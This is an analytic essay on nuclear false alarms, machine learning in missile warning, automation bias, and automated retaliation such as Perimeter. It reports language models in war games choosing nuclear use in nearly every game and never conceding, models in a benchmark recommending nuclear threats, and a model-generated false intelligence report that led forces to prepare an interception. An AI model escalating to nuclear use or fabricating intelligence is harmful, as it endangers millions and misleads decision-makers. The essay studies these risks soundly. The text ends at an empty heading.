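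The daily chance of attack is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody can measure it. One in 10,000 amounts to almost 4 percent a year, which is high for quiet times. If the daily chance is one in a million, the chance of a real attack is only about one half even after two independent alarms. Frightened leaders could also get this number badly wrong. If they believed it was 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 10,000, they would put the chance that an alarm was real at 91 percent instead of 9 percent.

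Real systems have done worse than one false alarm in 1,000 days. Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater also count four times in 1979 and 1980 when officers moved up to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders. That is about one day in 160. All four were false alarms, though one followed a real launch of Soviet missiles in a training exercise. At that rate, a single alarm in calm times would have less than a 2 percent chance of being real.

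### Four warnings that were wrong

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, falsely showed a mass raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes test data that entered the live warning computers by mistake. The popular version, that a technician had loaded a training tape, is more specific than official records. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats it.

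In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) relayed Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation of the false alarm to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at the bomber command and the Pentagon noticed signs that didn't fit a mass attack. The satellites and radars were working normally but had detected nothing to match the display. Officers concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack. Fighters had scrambled and the president's airborne command post had taken off, but nobody had raised the alert level of nuclear forces.

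The computer behind the display processed a drill as if it were sensor data, but the officers could compare the display with readings that came straight from the sensors. Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the chance of a repeat, and NORAD later built a separate test site for $16 million. Neither step would have prevented the next false alarm, which began in a different part of the system.

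NORAD constantly sent messages to three other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the chip cost 46 cents. At about 2.26 a.m. the bomber command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. They did so again on 6 June, when NORAD reproduced the error while trying to find its source.

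Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's staff also couldn't see what their own equipment was sending out. The procedures kept running even after everyone doubted the data. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

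Officials disagreed about how dangerous this was. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines. GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Starting a bomber's engines is far less serious than launching a missile, and the crews could switch them off again. But the duty officer at the bomber command had been instructed to alert the crews on any indication of attack. New instructions issued afterwards required a comparison with the sensors' own readings under most conditions. The senators also worried about the opposite mistake, in which officers busy investigating stray data fail to deal with a real attack that follows.

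A single Soviet officer had to make a similar judgment with less information. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a warning bunker near Moscow in the early hours of 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov recalled in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", but he reported a false alarm.

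Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm came from outside the satellite system. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, briefings had repeatedly described an American attack as massive, and five missiles didn't fit that description. Soviet ground radar also showed no missiles, but it could detect them only well after launch, so this proved little in the first minutes. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov admitted he had been far from certain. In those minutes he had only the satellite data and his belief that an American attack would be massive. That belief was reasonable in 1983, but it would be a poor guide against a state that plans limited strikes or might open a war with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

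The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov's doubt alone with stopping a Soviet launch. This goes beyond the evidence, because Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, and only they could have ordered a launch. Still, if he had reported the attack as real, his report would have reached them at a tense time, with a few minutes left to check it.

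The Soviet intelligence services added to this tension. From 1981 they ran a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", which gathered signs of Western preparations for war and used a computer model to estimate the risk. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said the agency's main objective was "not to miss" an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, an objective that gave it little reason to avoid false alarms.

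KGB officers in Western capitals could have corrected the model, since they knew the ordinary reasons a ministry might keep its lights on at night. Oleg Gordievsky, who worked at the KGB's London station while spying for Britain, later said that colleagues there didn't believe an attack was coming but reported the signs Moscow had asked for, which Moscow could then treat as confirmation. RYaN had many sources but no independent second sensor, because the same instructions shaped all their reports. The Soviet documents show that senior officials feared a Western first strike to varying degrees, but not how much of that fear came from the model.

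### What machine learning would change

The warning systems in these four cases did not use machine learning. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes the Pentagon's nuclear uses of it as "clearly taking a back seat" to uses in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some progress continues, though, for instance in the cybersecurity of nuclear command. An assessor therefore has to judge warning software that uses machine learning largely from how it works and how it performs on other tasks.

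A model can learn to recognise a launch much more easily than an attack. Countries test missiles and launch space rockets every year, so developers have real examples of burning rocket motors and many examples of things that resemble them. A model that reports where a missile came from and where it is heading can be trained on recorded launches. For a nuclear attack, as Horowitz notes, developers have only simulations, so a model that classifies an event as an attack also depends on what the simulations' designers believed about the enemy's plans.

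Testing can't quickly show that a warning system rarely gives false alarms. To be 95 percent confident that a system gives a false alarm on fewer than one day in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years. They can save time by replaying old recordings, but those cover only conditions that sensors have already recorded. A major update to the model also makes earlier results less useful. And if developers store large numbers of simulated attacks near live warning computers, they recreate the hazard of 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on live warning displays as if it were real.

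A model's reported confidence can mislead even when the model works well. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and ordinary days, and when it reports 99 percent confidence in an attack, it is right 99 percent of the time on that mixture. Such a report is then 99 times as likely during an attack as on an ordinary day. If the chance of attack was 1 in 10,000 before the report, it is only about 1 percent afterwards. If it was 1 in 100 before, it is 50 percent afterwards. A president who hears "99 percent" without this correction might fire under either damage curve.

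Deliberate deception is harder to guard against than accidents, because an enemy can make two sensors fail together. Horowitz warns that adversaries or third parties might hack warning software or spoof it by feeding it false signals. A rival has little reason to make B see a full attack, since B might respond with a real one, but a third party might want that response. A rival could also cause small false alarms for weeks until B's officers stopped taking them seriously, then attack.

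Forgery can do similar damage without touching a sensor. Shanahan describes deepfakes (fabricated audio or video recordings) of leaders making statements about a crisis, and language models that produce disinformation tailored to distort warning indicators. Suppose a fake recording of A's president convinces B's leaders that today's chance of attack is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Although the sensors work no worse than before, the next false alarm from a single sensor would lead B's leaders to put the probability of an attack at 0.91, above their threshold of 0.88 under proportional damage.

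Shanahan also expects errors to spread between connected systems. If warning software includes an intelligence model's threat estimate in its score, and leaders then add their own impression of the same intelligence, they count that intelligence twice. An assessor should ask which inputs a warning score already includes.

The main benefit of machine learning would be speed. Horowitz suggests that recognizing a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think carefully. In the earlier example of a 30-minute missile flight, software that cut the officers' assessment from three minutes to one would give the president twelve minutes to decide instead of ten. For the submarine missile that arrives in twelve minutes, the president would have one minute instead of none.

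These gains are small because software can't make a warhead rise above a radar's horizon any sooner. A state could gain much more time by acting on satellites alone. If the satellites detected the launch at minute two and the other steps stayed the same, the president would have 20 minutes, but in calm times the chance that the alarm was real would fall from 99 percent to 9 percent. Faster recognition therefore improves stability if leaders use the extra time to wait for the radar, but reduces it if they come to believe that launch on warning has become safe.

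### Whether officers would catch the mistake

Officials often answer worries about faulty software by pointing to the people who check it. How much those people help depends on their automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for or heeding evidence that it is wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for this bias in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

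The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by looking at the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with partly hidden pictures and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing.

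In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues then looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. They think military training may explain the difference. But the tests were three years apart, and people had become much more familiar with AI by 2025, so the difference may have other causes.

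Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials behind these percentages is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the percentages include trials in which the person's first answer already agreed with the AI. Rejecting correct advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified it as civilian.

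Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Trusting such descriptions would help in practice only if the people who certify real systems are reliable. An officer whose screen rates an alert as "highest" likewise depends on that rating being reliable.

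To apply such rates to warning, suppose an officer passes on every true alarm and 8.3 percent of false ones. In calm times, an alarm from a single sensor has a 9 percent chance of being real, and one that the officer passes on has a 54 percent chance. If the officer passes on 18.2 percent of false alarms, that chance is 35 percent. Such a check is useful, but much less so than an independent second sensor. It would be less useful still if the officer saw only the machine's summary, because people in the aircraft experiment could check the picture themselves.

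The experiment differs from nuclear warning in other ways. The participants worked alone on a task with no serious consequences, and they had good reason to be careful because the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a warning system might be right for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore make officers worse at catching its rare mistakes, especially if it filters out the everyday false signals they now practise on.

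The design also couldn't measure what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm. An officer who trusts warning software may miss an attack that the software doesn't flag. A state with secure submarines would then lose some missiles but could still retaliate. A state that depends on launch on warning would lose most of its force, so it has a strong reason to set the software's alarm threshold low and accept more false alarms.

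### When one satellite serves two kinds of war

Even if its sensors work properly, a warning system can also mislead when an enemy attacks them for a reason unrelated to nuclear war. Acton, Li and Zhao, in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, use "entanglement" for the ways nuclear and non-nuclear forces affect each other. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear attack but can also alert defences against conventional missiles. In a regional war, China might attack the satellites to help its conventional missiles get through. Washington might wrongly conclude that China was blinding it before a nuclear strike, an error that Acton and colleagues call "misinterpreted warning".

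The base-rate calculation shows why this is dangerous. Suppose B is in a severe crisis and its radar gives a false alarm while its satellites are working and detect no attack. Based on the evidence B has, the chance of a real attack is 9 percent, so B should wait. If A has already destroyed the satellites to win a conventional battle, the same radar alarm implies a 91 percent chance, because B has no satellite data to contradict it. B's leaders may also take the loss of the satellites as a sign that an attack is coming, which would push the figure higher. A would have brought B closer to launching without intending to threaten B's missiles.

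Acton and colleagues expect each country to respond differently. If the United States attacked Russian early-warning satellites, Russia might begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles, so that it could fire at very short notice if its radars detected an attack or were destroyed too. The United States might issue nuclear threats or strike the anti-satellite weapons, perhaps deep inside enemy territory. In its 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, it threatened possible nuclear use in response to attacks on command and warning systems. It might also fear losing the sensors it needs to find mobile missiles, and feel pressure to attempt damage limitation while it still could.

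Cyber operations carry a similar risk. A state that finds foreign code in its warning network may be unable to tell whether it is meant to collect intelligence or to disable the network during an attack. Machine-learning software makes this harder, because an intruder might alter a model or its data without causing any visible failure. If engineers find the intrusion during a crisis, they may have to advise leaders on whether to trust the next alarm before knowing what the intruder changed.

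Machine learning could also make warning satellites that also serve conventional forces more attractive targets. If better software lets the same infrared data guide conventional missile defences and locate launchers faster, an enemy gains more by destroying the satellites early in a conventional war. An assessor should list everything a warning sensor does besides nuclear warning, and ask whether a rival would have reason to attack it before anyone was considering nuclear use. Acton and colleagues found in 2018 that Chinese and Russian experts generally didn't regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. Acton's group thought this view made such escalation more likely, because leaders who ignore the danger in peacetime do less to reduce it and are readier to assume the worst in a war.

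## Judging decision aids and automated retaliation

After officers pass on a warning, software can affect the decision about how to respond in two ways. A decision aid summarises reports, predicts a rival's next move or drafts options, and a leader is free to ignore it. Automated retaliation fires weapons, or hands over the authority to fire them, once certain conditions hold. People often discuss both as AI in nuclear command, but they fail in different ways. A bad aid misleads a leader who could still have refused to follow it, whereas there may be nobody able to stop a bad retaliation system.

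### Language models as national leaders

The experiment that attracted the most publicity in 2026 was Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. It did not test decision aids or automated retaliation. Payne, of King's College London, is not Keith Payne, the former Pentagon official who criticised Cold War ideas of stability. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

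One state had better technology but a weaker army, and the other had the stronger army and a leader who liked taking risks. The scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to fear of a first strike, and 12 of the games had a deadline. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model.

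In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two were accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. No model picked any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models and used nuclear weapons in one game in six, counting games against itself. When it faced a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Testing it only without deadlines would therefore have made it look much safer than it was. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the difference.

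Some of the rules also pushed the games towards violence. The LessWrong forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* pointed out that accidents could only escalate a conflict, and only once it had reached nuclear levels. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games. Each game also had a winner and a loser, so a model that gave ground moved closer to defeat, whereas a real leader can concede an island and still be far better off than after a nuclear war.

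No people played in the tournament, though a New York Post headline called the models "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) defends the headline as accurate but argues that fear of AI launching weapons distracts researchers and policymakers from more realistic threats.

All three companies have since released newer models, so an assessor can't infer from Payne's rates how current ones would behave. A model playing a leader also has a different task from one advising a leader. The player has to win a game, whereas the adviser answers someone who can ask for reasons, consult other people or do nothing.

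### Models that recommend a course of action

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing advice than Payne had. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a particular nuclear state should do. The models could recommend no escalation, or they could recommend threatening or using force, either conventional or nuclear. The team also included 75 scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They ran every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers in total.

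Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its crisis answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Jensen and colleagues worry that decision aids that suggest nuclear threats this often could help make such threats seem normal.

The 2 percent figure is closer to Payne's result than it seems, because Payne's 20 in 21 counts whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. A chance of about 9 percent per decision would produce Payne's figure. A model that seldom recommends nuclear use in a single answer could still do so at some point in a long crisis if staff consult it every few hours.

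The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent some runs recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use while others did not. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 40 percent of runs on average. An officer who asks five times and passes on the most forceful answer has a 92 percent chance of getting that advice, compared with 40 percent for an officer who asks once. Neither officer's superior would know how the model had answered the other times, unless someone had decided in advance to report every run.

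The models' answers also varied with the state they were advising. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may be partly reasonable, since countries have different doctrines. In one check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Language may matter as well. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Touchent, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

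The multiple-choice format left out much of what a good adviser would do, such as ask for more information or suggest a private message to the rival. When models could reject all the options, they did so in 12 of 64 crisis answers. The study also has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite a separate simulated crisis between the United States and China in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts.

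### False reports and too many true ones

A language model can also contribute to a crisis without anyone asking it about using nuclear weapons. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, describes a case from that spring, uncovered by CNN. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to generate an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. This was false, but American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

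Biddle's title is too strong, because several more decisions would have separated an armed interception from a war. The case is still serious. The analyst was using the model for routine intelligence work, so a rule keeping software out of launch decisions would not have applied.

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that accurate information can also lead to bad decisions. They worry that leaders may receive warnings, images and interpretations faster than they can absorb them. Leaders also have psychological blind spots that better data would not remove. One is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. Another is a tendency to focus on an immediate aim, such as saving troops, and lose sight of remote consequences,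 such as famine.

Slovic and Lin support this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent in a group told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent in a group told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

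The participants were members of the public and no AI was involved, so the experiment supports the claim about human judgment but not the claim that software makes that judgment worse. It also shows that people's choices depend heavily on which options are listed. Staff are likely to ask a language model for such lists, and a model that adds one extreme option for completeness could make a nuclear strike more attractive.

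The invented states can show how too much information becomes dangerous. Suppose A's leaders think there is a 5 percent chance that B is about to attack, and software correctly reports that B's missile trucks are leaving their garrison. B would move its trucks before 90 percent of attacks, but also in 60 percent of crises in which it only wanted to protect them. The report should therefore raise A's estimate from 5 percent to about 7. Suppose instead that A's leaders learn of the same movement five times, through a satellite image, an intercepted message, two summaries and a forecast. If they treat these as five independent pieces of evidence, their estimate rises to 29 percent. That is above A's threshold of 26 percent under proportional damage, so A has a reason to fire before the trucks scatter.

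A well-designed aid could prevent this mistake by tracing all five reports to one movement and reminding A's leaders that a frightened state would also move its trucks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that AI could improve how officials process, verify and present warning information. Saving time could also help because, as Horowitz points out, people under pressure tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgment. Horowitz also notes that tired, angry or poorly trained people make deadly mistakes in war, some of which software might prevent.

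An aid might also help by describing how a crisis could escalate. Payne's games partly support this. In one, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for signs of a first strike, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" but still chose an expanded nuclear campaign. The models' predictions were even less reliable. On the last turn of one game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. These results suggest using such models to list the ways a crisis might develop, but not to predict which one will happen.

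### Perimeter

The best-known system for automated retaliation is Perimeter, a Soviet system that did not use machine learning. Many writers call it Dead Hand. It was meant to guarantee a Soviet response even if an American first strike killed the country's leaders, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call it fundamentally defensive in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*.

In most of the accounts that Horowitz summarises, when Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it notified the Soviet General Staff and waited for a response. If none came, it transferred launch authority to local commanders. It then fired communication rockets that sent them the order to launch a nuclear strike on the United States.

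Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether it ever became fully operational, as Horowitz notes. Schwartz and Horowitz, however, state plainly that Moscow deployed it. They also describe the last step differently, saying that authority passes to a lower-level official who operates the system. It matters whether that official had to make a decision or just pass on an order, because an official who could wait and look for other evidence would be a safeguard, as Petrov was in the 1983 false alarm. If the rockets carried the order, the only human safeguard left would be a commander willing to disobey it.

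The United States automated a different part of this process. Its emergency message system sent the launch order to dispersed commanders automatically, but only after a person had activated it. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the country needs a dead hand of its own.

The worked example illustrates the argument for an automated retaliation system. It counted 51 surviving missiles on the assumption that B's leaders and communications would also survive. If A had an even chance of preventing any launch order from getting through, its expected loss from striking first would halve. A's threshold would fall from 0.26 to 0.13 under proportional damage, or from 0.87 to 0.44 under saturating damage. A system that made retaliation certain would restore the original figures. It could also calm B's leaders, who would no longer have to launch on warning to ensure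 that their missiles were used.

The drawback is that the system might hand over authority to fire by mistake. Suppose B's system wrongly detects a nuclear explosion on one day in 1,000, and loses contact with B's leaders on one day in 1,000. If the two faults are unrelated, they will coincide about once in a million days. But if A destroys B's main command post with conventional bombs, contact is already lost. From then on, there is a one in 1,000 chance each day that the system will hand over authority by mistake. Requiring a loss of contact would therefore stop providing protection in the kind of war where B was most likely to have the system switched on.

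### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

Perimeter was meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack, but a government could use automation to get its way in a smaller dispute. Schwartz and Horowitz imagine Russia invading Estonia and threatening a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation and break the taboo against using nuclear weapons. If a machine would carry it out, however, NATO can no longer count on Russia's leaders changing their minds.

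Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in survey experiments on British members of parliament and the British public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and had threatened a nuclear attack on countries such as the United Kingdom if they came to Estonia's aid. Participants found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia would carry it out through automation.

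Members of parliament are a better sample for this question than the public alone, because some of them might advise or join a government in such a crisis. But they were answering a survey about a hypothetical threat. In a real crisis, they would first have to believe that Russia had built the system and switched it on, and Russia would have a strong incentive to lie. Payne's games were less encouraging for anyone planning to use nuclear threats, because the opposing model de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear signal, threat or strike.

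Even if automation makes threats more effective, it may also make nuclear war more likely. Removing people's ability to call off a strike makes the threat believable, but prevents them from stopping a strike triggered by mistake. The machine must also recognise the action that should trigger a strike, and it might mistake a relief convoy or a faulty radar track for the start of an intervention.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that NATO has a 50 percent chance of intervening against an ordinary threat and that, if it did, Russia would have a 5 percent chance of using nuclear weapons. The total chance of nuclear use is 2.5 percent. Now suppose that automation cuts the chance of intervention to 20 percent but raises the chance of nuclear use after an intervention to 60 percent, and adds a 1 percent chance of a false trigger if NATO stays out. The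 total rises to 12.8 percent, about five times as high, even though the threat deters NATO much more effectively. With these figures, automation would have to cut the chance of intervention below about 2.5 percent to make nuclear use less likely than under the ordinary threat.

### Horowitz on confidence and risk

Horowitz's main argument is that the more confident a state is that it can retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it should be to use AI in risky ways. A government that trusts its submarines to survive a first strike gains little from a faster but less reliable warning system, while one that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in the first few minutes may accept a higher chance of an accident. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

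The danger also changes as people gain experience with a technology. Horowitz describes three stages:

- At first, people trust the technology more than it deserves, which encourages automation bias. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air defence system trusted its false identifications of aircraft and fired on their own side.
- After accidents or disappointments, a "trust gap" opens and people distrust a system that has become good. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already reliable. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.
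- With enough experience, trust comes to match performance, and both kinds of mistake become less common.

Together, these two ideas suggest that the most dangerous case is an insecure state in the first stage, because it has a strong motive to automate and trusts the resulting system too much. They also suggest that some distrust is useful. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap could protect against automation bias in missile warning, even if the software works well.

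Perimeter supports the argument only if confidence depends on more than the number of weapons. The Soviet Union had a huge arsenal and missile submarines, but according to Schwartz and Horowitz, it built Perimeter in case an American strike killed the people who could order a launch. A state can trust its missiles and still doubt its chain of command, so an assessor needs to judge the two separately.

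Russia's Poseidon is harder to judge. President Putin announced it in 2018 as an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a massive nuclear warhead. Horowitz describes it as closer to a torpedo that could, in theory, wait for years near an enemy coast. In spring 2026, Horowitz wrote that experts still disagreed about whether it existed and how close it was to deployment. In August, Schwartz and Horowitz listed nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing to get past missile defences.

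Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its weaker conventional forces, which could make it depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That may be true, but it is a different reason from doubting that it could retaliate. Poseidon fits the argument about retaliation better as a response to missile defence, if Russian leaders really fear that such defences would stop their surviving missiles. Horowitz also expects most countries to avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons that would weaken their control, but admits that Russia is a large exception.

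In the narrow sense of stability, the underwater drone's design is less worrying than its lack of a crew. It could destroy a port and any submarines in it but not inland silos, so it adds little to a first strike. The greater danger is that it could lose contact for months while carrying a live warhead, with nobody on board to judge whether a war has started. The US Air Force took the opposite approach with its new B-21 bomber. The general in charge of the service's bombers said in 2016, "I like the man in the loop", particularly because the aircraft would carry nuclear weapons.

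The contrast between the B-21 and Poseidon matches Horowitz's prediction, but two countries are weak evidence because they differ in other ways. Horowitz points out that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers and may prefer machines that can't refuse an order. Such distrust could explain Poseidon just as well as insecurity does. It explains Perimeter less well, since an autocrat obsessed with control would be unlikely to want a system that gives launch authority to local commanders.

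An analyst can also reason in a circle by treating every risky system as proof that its owner felt insecure, since no case could then count against the theory. The analyst can avoid this by first estimating a state's confidence from other evidence, such as how many submarines it keeps at sea and how well it protects its command posts. A state that scored well on these measures and still automated its retaliation would count against Horowitz's theory.

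### Questions for an assessor

The first five questions apply mainly to decision aids and the rest to automated retaliation, but a system that does both should be judged on all of them.

- Where can the output end up, and will the person who finally reads it know that a model helped write it? The analyst's report on the Chinese ship led to military preparations.
- Does the system give the same answer when staff ask again, reword the question or use another language? If not, leaders should see the full range of answers.
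- Who chooses the options it presents, and does the list include waiting, conceding something or contacting the rival?
- How many separate observations support its conclusion, and does it offer an innocent explanation for the rival's behaviour?
- Did developers test it under deadlines and with data that resemble a crisis? Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the key challenges in making AI safe for nuclear decision-making tasks.
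- What has to happen before the system fires a weapon or hands over authority, and could a single event, such as a conventional strike on a command post, meet several of those conditions?
- Who can stop it, how long would they have, and what could they check that the system has not already filtered?
- Which fear is it supposed to remove, and could a deeper bunker, a second radio link or another submarine at sea do the same without the risk of an automatic launch?
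- What does the rival believe about it? A rival that has never heard of a dead hand won't be deterred by it, and one that mistakes it for a system to enforce territorial threats may decide to attack its communications early.

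## Tracing the arms-race response

A crisis may pass in days, but a government that comes out of it afraid of losing its missiles to an attack can spend the next ten years building more. An assessor judging country A's tracking system or missile defence therefore has to predict what A's rival, B, will build in response, and why. A can slow the build-up by threatening B's forces less if B is building because it fears a first strike, but this will have little effect if B is building to please its arms industry or intimidate a neighbour.

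### The Soviet build-ups

Until 1962 Khrushchev tolerated having only a small force of long-range weapons. An official American history, quoted by Acton in Colby and Gerson, calls this a "second-best strategic posture". The decisions to send missiles to Cuba and expand the long-range force came soon after Khrushchev learned of the American first-strike plan. The timing suggests that fear was a motive, though he also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

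By the 1970s the Soviet Union could retaliate after any American attack, yet it kept building nuclear weapons. Some American analysts had expected it to stop because they assumed it was arming mainly to protect its forces. David Yost treats this failed prediction as evidence against arms-race stability. Acton replies that the analysts had misunderstood the theory. Under the theory, the Soviet Union would keep building until its forces were secure, but it might have other reasons to continue after that. According to interviews with senior Soviet officials, the arms industry used its political influence to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, including some they didn't want. Soviet planners also prepared to fight a nuclear war, which gave them a use for weapons that could destroy American missiles.

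Vulnerability can therefore start a build-up that may continue even after the vulnerability is gone. Acton proposes a fairer test of the theory: whether states that fear for their forces start building. The Soviet Union did so in 1962, but one case is weak support. China is harder for the theory to explain because, judging by Wu's model, it seems to have gone decades without assured retaliation and still kept a small force. A full test would also check whether states with secure forces build up just as often, since fear would then explain little.

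It is also hard to say when Soviet leaders stopped being afraid. Acton notes that American missiles were far more accurate than Soviet ones and kept improving. In 1972, a Soviet general could have believed that the country's silos were safe but doubted that they would still be safe in 1982.

The weapons a state buys give some clues to its motives. A state that fears a first strike should spend on decoys, tunnels, mobile launchers and submarines at sea, and lose interest in buying more once enough of its missiles would survive an attack. Large, accurate missiles in fixed silos fit this motive badly, because they are easy to target and useful for striking first. Mobile weapons alone are weak evidence of fear, since every nuclear state has mobile missiles, missile submarines or both. A programme that starts soon after a rival gains a threatening capability is stronger evidence. Records of who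 asked for the weapons would be better still, but they usually come out decades later.

### The bargain of 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, barred both from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each country could keep 100 interceptors at each of two sites, until a 1974 protocol limited each to one site. In the foreword to Colby and Gerson, Schelling traces the treaty to Wohlstetter's argument about vulnerable forces, since a defence works best against the few missiles left after a first strike.

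Defences also gave the other side a reason to add warheads. The United States began putting several warheads on each missile partly to get through Soviet defences and so preserve its ability to retaliate. These warheads later became accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos, which gave Moscow more reason to fear a first strike.

The treaty removed one motive for building missiles, but the Soviet build-up of the 1970s continued. Acton credits the treaty with a modest positive effect on stability, even if Moscow signed it for other reasons. Nobody can know how many more missiles the two sides would have built without it.

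### Adding interceptors to the example

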